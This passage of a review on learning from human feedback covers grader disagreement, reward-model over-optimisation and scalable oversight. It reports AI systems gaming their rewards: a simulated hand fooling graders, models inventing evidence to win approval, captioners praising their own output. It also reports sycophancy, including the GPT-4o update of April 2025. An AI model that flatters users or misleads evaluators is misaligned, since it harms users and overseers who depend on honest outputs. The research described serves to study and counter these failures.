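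Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20 per cent who need it and −1 point to everyone else. Including it raises the average by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But graders vote against it by 80 to 20, so an answer that includes it scores about 1.39 lower than one that doesn't.

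Training the policy then magnifies the difference. With a drift penalty of β = 0.05 and two answers that start out equally likely, the best policy in theory omits the grant about a trillion times for every time it mentions it, even though a fifth of the graders wanted the information.

Giving more weight to strong feelings could let the people with the most extreme preferences dominate. Developers also can't measure strength of feeling if each person judges only one pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that a group in which nobody cares produces the same 50–50 result as a group split evenly between two passionate sides. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell these groups apart.

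### Bringing graders closer together

Developers mostly try to reduce disagreement before training. Lv and colleagues used several common methods together:

- In a calibration round, each expert judged 20 practice pairs that the researchers had already discussed and labelled. Experts had to agree with at least 80 per cent of these labels and talk through their answers before starting work.
- Written guidelines warned against favouring a report for its length, formatting or number of citations. If one report was better in some ways and worse in others, answering the actual question mattered most, then usefulness, completeness and coherence.
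- Five per cent of each batch consisted of pairs with known labels. Experts who fell below 80 per cent on these stopped work and trained again.
- The majority's choice became the final label. If a fourth expert could not produce a majority, the researchers discarded the pair.

They report 71.4 per cent agreement after these measures but no rate from before them, so it is unclear how much each one helped. InstructGPT's results also give reason for caution about screening. The graders who had supplied no training data had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with each other more often than those who had passed it.

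A priority order like the one in the guidelines can lead graders to agree even if they would otherwise weigh these qualities differently. Rubrics go further by having graders judge one criterion at a time. Neither method shows that the developers chose the right priorities.

Having several people judge each pair reduces the effect of independent mistakes, but it takes time they could spend on new pairs. For this reason, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per comparison, despite the improvement from 72 to 77 per cent with three. Removing the graders who agreed least with others did not make their reward model more accurate. Judgements that graders were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

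### Keeping the disagreement

Other researchers train models to represent disagreement instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a grader prefers A to B is then:

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, about 92 per cent of graders should choose A. If both are 2, only 64 per cent should. The model can therefore learn that A is better on average but that graders disagree about it.

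The researchers tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, where some workers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained a model on both sets together without labelling which was which. Differences between answers explained only 53 per cent of the variation in the model's predicted scores, compared with 89 per cent when it was trained on helpfulness alone and 77 per cent on harmlessness alone. The lower figure for the combined set showed that the graders were applying different standards.

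This information can make a reward model less likely to score a harmful answer above a safe one. The researchers tested this with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time. A version that predicted a range of scores, and ranked answers by the low end of that range, did so 13.4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers to harmless requests fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models.

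Zhang and colleagues used a similar method to find pairs that divide graders. They measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than one on which graders agreed, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 44 and 49 per cent, even when trained on every individual vote. Models that predicted a range scored between 58 and 65 per cent and were about as accurate as the ordinary models at predicting which answer people preferred, but they would still miss many divided pairs. Replacing the graders with a language model does not solve the problem either, since on MultiPref a model grader picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of the divided pairs and 73.1 per cent of those with a clear favourite.

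A range of scores shows that people disagree, but not who holds which view. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that this is a problem for tasks with several steps, where a system needs to follow one group's wishes throughout.

Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, does not give each answer a single score. It looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. Majority preferences sometimes form a cycle, with most people preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In theory, the policy then varies its answers. But if one answer beats every other by a majority, the policy always gives that answer. In the earlier example with three answers, it would always choose A, which 40 per cent of the graders ranked last.

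## Outputs that win approval without being right, 2017 to 2026

Combining the judgements of several graders largely removes the mistakes that differ between them, but the system still learns any mistake they all make. Suppose that each grader, working separately, has a 30 per cent chance of picking the worse of two answers. A majority of three graders then picks the better answer 78 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98 per cent. Now suppose that the worse answer is worded so confidently that each grader has a 70 per cent chance of picking it. The majority of three is then wrong 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of 25 about 98 per cent.

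A reward model has the same problem. It learns to score the better answer 0.85 points higher than the worse one in the first case and 0.85 points lower in the second. More comparisons only make these estimates more precise. The agreement rate does not reveal the problem either, because two graders agree 58 per cent of the time in both cases.

Graders' shared preference for a confident tone is a pattern that a network can learn, unlike their random mistakes. The preference applies to every prompt, and a policy can use a confident tone whether or not its answer is correct.

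### Two early cases

When OpenAI and DeepMind first trained agents on comparisons of video clips, one task was to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which looked to the graders like a successful grasp. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the graders judge depth.

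The summarising model that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 is a less clear-cut case. It copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news articles. Copying kept most of the summaries true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had learned by imitating human-written summaries.

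However, accuracy alone does not explain the graders' choices. They preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary 89 per cent of the time, and those of a Reddit post 97 per cent of the time. The researchers had wanted summaries in the model's own words, but the graders favoured copied text. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some graders mainly checked for copying.

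### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much a confident tone affects graders. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer "how to" questions. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive, and others included one to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained factual errors, repetition and several other faults. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

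| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. They reported about one error for every eleven the researchers found, compared with more than one for every two in the cautious answers. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their counts are not neutral. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left fewer opportunities for errors.

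Complex language did not hide factual errors in the same way, but it did hide repetition. Crowdworkers found repetition in 3.2 per cent of the answers written in complex language, while the researchers found it in 15.2 per cent.

Other crowdworkers gave answers an overall score from 1 to 5. These scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and complexity (0.53), although good answers may just seem more assertive. Graders preferred longer answers until they became repetitive. In an earlier part of the study, refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors had much less effect.

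One result suggests that people's general impression of an answer affects how they judge its individual faults. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The swap made the answer irrelevant but no less true, yet crowdworkers were more likely to say that it contained factual errors.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user said they liked it.

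To find out whether graders had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. A statistical model used these features to predict which reply the grader had chosen, and was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

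No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Training can magnify even a small effect like this. If graders choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 56 per cent of the time, the reward model scores it 0.24 points higher. With a drift penalty of β = 0.05, the best policy in theory then gives the agreeable reply about 124 times as often as the other.

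Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on human comparisons. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. For each, they produced a persuasive reply that agreed with the user, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 per cent of the time.

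People showed a similar weakness. Five crowdworkers, without internet access, judged each pair of a sycophantic reply and a correction with an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Other users had stated the misconceptions, so the crowdworkers were choosing the argument that seemed more convincing, not one that flattered their own views. Some of the false arguments were very good, as the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

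### Is human approval the cause?

Two studies from late 2026 tested when sycophancy appears in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each stage for three open model families. After learning from demonstrations, and before any training on preferences, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

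Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models gave up correct answers 59 to 78 per cent of the time, more often than the later versions. Both studies found sycophancy in models that had learned from demonstrations.

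This weakens the claim that comparisons are the main cause, at least in open models. Human approval could still contribute, because demonstrations may come from people who write agreeable answers or from older models that learned to please graders. Sharma and colleagues' results fit a mixed explanation, since some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. They pointed out that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it.

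### Checking answers before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to find. They used two kinds of task with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

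The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had typically written two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward matched human judgements almost as well as one person's judgements matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

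Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming |
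|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgements overall | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

True accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, it fell from about 52 to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing between two answers.

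The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. The original question-answering model sometimes argued for one option and ended up supporting the other, while the trained one argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the person judging cited them as a reason to agree. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, so people relied more on running tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test that its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests, but its judge's first test showed that it was wrong.

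### How far the experiment resembles real training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and published a critique on the website ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The policy could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and since it could not earn a higher reward by being right, it could only learn to make its arguments sound right.

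Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model by giving both models the full passages, using a newer language model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with people, repair the version with the specialised reward model or retrain the programming model. They found that roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions had also been cut short. A strict limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

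*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, contains a reply from Wen's team. The team argued that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that people with little time cannot check a long article for every answer either.

The reply is partly convincing, because graders often judge answers without reading every source. But a developer who noticed that most questions had no findable answer would fix those questions before training. The results with people still stand, since they accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a policy learns to persuade when the reward cannot depend on the facts, but it doesn't show much about how often this happens in ordinary training, where a correct answer usually has a better chance of earning a high reward.

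### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours.

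OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of why an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish measurements of each change's effect.

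Unlike hired graders, users rate answers that may flatter them personally. A hired grader has less reason to be pleased when an answer calls someone else's business plan brilliant.

OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. The new model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model also seemed to like it. This trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it rewarded the same agreeableness that the ratings had encouraged in training. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

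OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It would also treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a release, even if the evidence was only an expert's impression. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let some volunteers try certain updates early, but it did not promise to stop training on user ratings.

### Measurements on 2026 models

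Sycophancy remains common. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. When told which choice a person was leaning towards, every model gave more considerations for it than against it. Sycophancy showed no upward trend over time. The measure does not show that the advice was bad, because a person may be leaning towards the right choice.

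Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared a model's accuracy with users' opinions of it. They created versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions and tested how well each stuck to correct answers when a simulated user kept objecting. About 400 people then used the same versions, half to discuss political questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written.

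| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure | Agreement with users' stated views on language research |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 54.8% |
| None | 59.6% | 71.7% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 8.7% | 89.5% |

People found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the version without special instructions. A developer who trained on such ratings would therefore favour a less accurate model. But the ratings did not rise further when the model became more sycophantic than usual. The final emails were about equally good with every version. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so the ratings do not show how people react to having a specific factual error corrected.

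### Instructions, time, tools and experts

Better instructions help only if graders can follow them. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They paid 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the typical worker earned more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to check both answers for several kinds of error. Instructions still had some effect on overall scores, which followed the listed errors more closely when people had gone through the list first.

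Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before the conversation that a reward model had to score. This made the model choose truthful replies more often, but it still did much worse than a perfect judge.

More time should help when graders have the evidence in front of them. The correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions came from several people who worked without a time limit. But effort alone did not prevent mistakes in the experiment. People judging answers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote more varied tests, yet made more mistakes in judging them. No one in the study judged the same outputs with more time, so it does not show how much time would have been enough.

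Tools also have limits. The programmers could run any program, but a test only helps if it covers the case in which the program fails. The white lines in the robot simulation worked better because they gave graders exactly the information they lacked. Language models that point out possible errors to graders are a more general attempt to provide such information.

Hosking and colleagues suggested using trained graders with a financial incentive to be accurate. Wen and colleagues did much of this. They dismissed 10 of 45 recruits for the reading task and 10 of 20 for programming after a trial period, and they paid $3 for a correct judgement of an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. Even so, between 71 and 90 per cent of the people in each group made more mistakes in judging the model's outputs after it was trained. Greater expertise may still help. The researchers in Hosking's study found far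 more errors than the crowdworkers did, and OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem that had not shown up in users' ratings. But the researchers probably also took more care, so their results do not show how much of the difference came from knowledge and how much from effort.

Changing the reward worked better than changing the graders. Wen and colleagues also rewarded their models for correctness, using the answer key for the reading questions and the full set of tests for the programs. Accuracy rose, and wrong outputs misled people far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the model's explanations stayed unconvincing, so people more often said they were unsure. This remedy requires a correct answer that somebody already knows, which is not available when a user asks whether to leave a job or end a friendship.

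## Making scarce human judgement go further, 2022 to 2026

Developers still depend on people's judgement for tasks without a known correct answer. But a policy produces far more outputs in training than people can read, and some outputs are too difficult for the available graders to judge, even one at a time. A stand-in grader, such as a reward model, helps with the volume but not the difficulty, because it learns to repeat the graders' mistakes.

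### How true quality rises and falls

When a policy trains too hard against a reward model, its true quality eventually falls while its predicted score keeps rising. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this over-optimisation with summaries, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements for whole training runs would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models. They then trained policies against the small models and used the large one to measure true quality.

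With reinforcement learning, true quality followed this formula:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

- R(d) is the gain in true quality over the starting model.
- d is the distance from the starting model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence that the drift penalty uses.
- α sets how much quality improves with distance at first.
- β sets how quickly that benefit shrinks.

Quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, it is back where it started. The table shows invented examples with α = 1:

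| Distance, d | Gain if β = 0.4 | Gain if β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) | 2.13 |
| 6.4 | 1.65 | 2.24 (peak) |
| 12.2 | 0 | 1.52 |

A slightly better reward model, with a lower β, therefore allows much longer training and a higher peak.

The researchers also tested best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The formula for this method is R(d) = d · (α − β · d). They chose it using results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

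Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to two kinds of error. The first is random noise, which slows progress but doesn't reverse it. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half of any increase in the score is real. They think the decline comes mainly from the second kind, which occurs when the policy writes answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy keeps writing longer answers after the extra length stops helping.

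The drift penalty did not prevent this. It had the same effect as stopping training early and did not measurably improve quality at a given distance, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. Doing without a reward model does not help either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's choices as the measure of quality.

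Gao and colleagues defined the large model's judgements as correct in their experiments. Human graders also approve of some outputs that only look good, and the formula does not include that error.

### What more comparisons achieve

Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more comparisons led to higher true quality and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to true quality.

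They found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the permitted KL divergence, which equals d². The logarithm appears because training resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where the best of a thousand draws is only a little better than the best of a hundred.

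They tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters. For their smallest reward model, the proposed curve, based on √(log M), explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality. A curve based on log M explained almost as much, at 99.0 per cent, while one based on √M explained 80.3 per cent. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

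If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 11 per cent. The permitted KL divergence would rise by log 10, or 2.3, so the policy could also move only a little further from its starting point.

Fresh judgements during training should be more valuable. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β · d · log k to the gain. In the first example above, one new round of feedback halfway to the peak would raise the gain at the peak from 1.79 to 3.04. This figure is calculated, not measured, and depends on α and β staying the same in every round.

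### Updating the stand-in with written feedback

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested repeated updates on two tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for research proposals on AI alignment. Stronger models took the place of the human expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 used for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. They gave each output written feedback and a score. The stand-in grader was based on the same model as the policy.

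The basic procedure was:

1. The policy trains for 50 steps on the stand-in's scores.
2. The expert scores about 100 outputs to check whether true quality has clearly fallen.
3. If it has not, training continues. If it has, training stops and the expert writes feedback on new outputs.
4. The researchers use this feedback to update the stand-in, and training resumes.

The researchers updated the stand-in either by giving it a new prompt or by fine-tuning it to reproduce the expert model's written judgements. A new prompt might include a rubric that the expert had written after comparing its own grading with the stand-in's. Fine-tuned stand-ins were harder to over-optimise against, so the researchers updated them every few hundred steps without waiting for quality to fall.

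For comparison, they trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took up to around 100,000 samples. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered, and how many fewer expert samples it needed:

| Stand-in grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated with rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
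| Fine-tuned on feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics did not help with the research plans, since a stand-in that was never updated did at least as well. For the stories, nearly all the improvement came from the first update. The prompt-based method used most of its expert samples to check for over-optimisation and to choose between prompts.

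Scores alone were a poor substitute for written feedback. A stand-in trained only on the expert's scores had as much data as the version that recovered the full gain for stories, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. In a smaller test, written feedback without scores worked as well as both together.

These savings might be smaller with people. Ye and Benton measured savings in samples rather than hours, and a person needs longer to explain a judgement than to give a score. Judgements may also vary more among human experts than within a single model. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. The results are good evidence that explanations make a stand-in more reliable, but they don't show how many hours of human work this would save.

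### Choosing what to grade

Another way to save labour is to collect judgements only on the most informative outputs. Ye and Benton tried selecting outputs on which the stand-in's scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method worked better than random selection, but they tested the methods only for updating the stand-in's prompt, which has room for few examples.

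In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had better results using a reward model's estimates of its own uncertainty to help choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000. The method also updated the reward model and policy as labels arrived and added a small positive amount to every reward, so choosing the comparisons may explain only part of the gain. The researchers expect their method to match ordinary training on a billion labels with only a million, but this is an extrapolation.

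### Marking individual steps

Graders can also provide more information about each output than a single mark. Such a mark gives full credit to a solution with two errors that cancel out. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people mark every step of solutions to mathematics problems and trained a verifier model to predict the marks. This verifier improved performance by about 8 per cent compared with verifiers trained only on whether the final answer was right, but the marking took a lot of labour.

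Later researchers looked for ways to mark steps without people. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one, called Math-Shepherd, which has a model finish the solution several times from each step. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer from step three, but only one of eight does from step four, step four probably contains the mistake. The method requires a known final answer.

A model that has learned to mark reasoning steps is still a stand-in for human judgement. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that policies can exploit the model's systematic errors to raise their scores without reasoning any better.

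### Models that grade by written principles

Developers can also replace human graders with a language model that follows written instructions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) wrote a list of principles. A language model used them to revise its own answers, and the revised answers became demonstrations. It also used them to choose the less harmful of two answers, and these choices provided comparisons.

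Vague instructions make this kind of grader easy to exploit. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe images in detail. In one version, a model grader compared each description with a reference and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. The smaller models learned to praise their own descriptions instead of describing the image. After training, one of them won only 7.8 per cent of comparisons with its original version.

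The researchers' own method used specific criteria. Five models described each image, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then looked for details that most of the descriptions mentioned but the policy had missed or got wrong. It turned these into pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether the description quoted the writing on a cake. Policies trained with these criteria won more comparisons than those trained with any of the other methods. A language model judged these comparisons too, although the researchers chose a test whose verdicts agree well with people's.

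People and model graders can also share the work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had both check facts in AI outputs. Combining their ratings according to the model's confidence gave better results than either alone.

### Human time and machine cost

These studies mostly count labels, but the savings matter because each label can take an expert a long time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review each program. At that pace, the roughly 3,000 expert samples in Ye and Benton's rubric experiment with stories would take one person 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The 100,000 samples for training directly on the expert's scores would take about 40 years of full-time work.

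Models are much cheaper than people, even for expert work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 per problem. This is the cost of solving a problem, not of grading an answer, but it suggests how large the difference in cost can be.

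### Critiques that help people find flaws

Cheap substitutes for human judgement don't help if people can't tell which outputs are good. Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise systems whose work is hard for people to judge. One approach is to have a language model point out possible flaws, because people can usually check a specific criticism more easily than they can find the flaw themselves.

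Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this with summaries that covered one aspect of a long text. People listed as many flaws as they could, either alone or with eight suggestions from a model. With help, they found about 50 per cent more. More help could also mean more false criticisms, so the researchers had people write some misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. The writers then judged whether the graders' criticisms were valid:

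| Misleading summaries | Without help | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Graders found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of false alarms therefore hardly changed, but their number rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary because people made more criticisms in total. The help added little to the time people took.

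Saunders and colleagues found signs that models could recognise poor answers without being able to explain in their critiques what was wrong, and no clear evidence that this gap was smaller in larger models.

McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. They trained a critic, CriticGPT, with reinforcement learning from human judgements. To give graders something definite to look for, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them. Contractors then rated critiques partly by whether the critiques mentioned these bugs.

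CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand, although they had a median of five years' experience with the programming language. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to shorter human reviews, then to the contractors' lack of specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. For naturally occurring errors, graders preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

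CriticGPT also reported far more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial objections than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human grader had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person looked at the answer and the critique, and 24 per cent of the time found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second graders gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6 per cent of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a persuasive but false critique could also lower a rating. Still,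 they show that the original graders had missed many serious problems.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted judgements. They warned that critics could introduce new biases that all graders would share.

### When help does not make people more accurate

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a newer study, had less encouraging results. Participants knew that the model they were judging was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions, of which GPT-4 alone got 75 per cent right. All of them could talk to the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. In the second, people checked GPT-4's long answers online, and half also received research guidance from GPT-4.

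Neither kind of help gave an overall advantage, although reading arguments for both sides improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In the second experiment, both groups became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were incorrect.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both people working alone and the chatbot alone. They concluded that part of the advantage probably came from facts that the people knew and the model did not. A person can do well by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest without judging its reasoning, but this strategy becomes less useful as models learn more.

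How much people rely on an AI assistant also depends on what it shows them. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, an assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. Like the white lines in the robot-hand simulation, these give people information they lack and leave the decision to them.

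Another option is debate, in which models argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether hearing a critic's arguments helps such a judge reward a stronger model correctly. It also describes earlier tests of oversight in four games, including debate. In those tests, debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

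### When the answer key is wrong

Even an answer key depends on experts, who have to write it. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for problems with answers that were easy to check but hard to guess, and converted the answers to numbers so that a program could mark them. GPT-6 Astra missed one problem, but at first it appeared to have missed several more. When the researchers went back to the specialists about these, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case.

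In training, errors like these would have penalised correct answers. If a key contains the wrong number, every correct attempt earns 0 and only an attempt that gives the same wrong number earns 1. Extra attempts don't help, because the program marks them all against that number.

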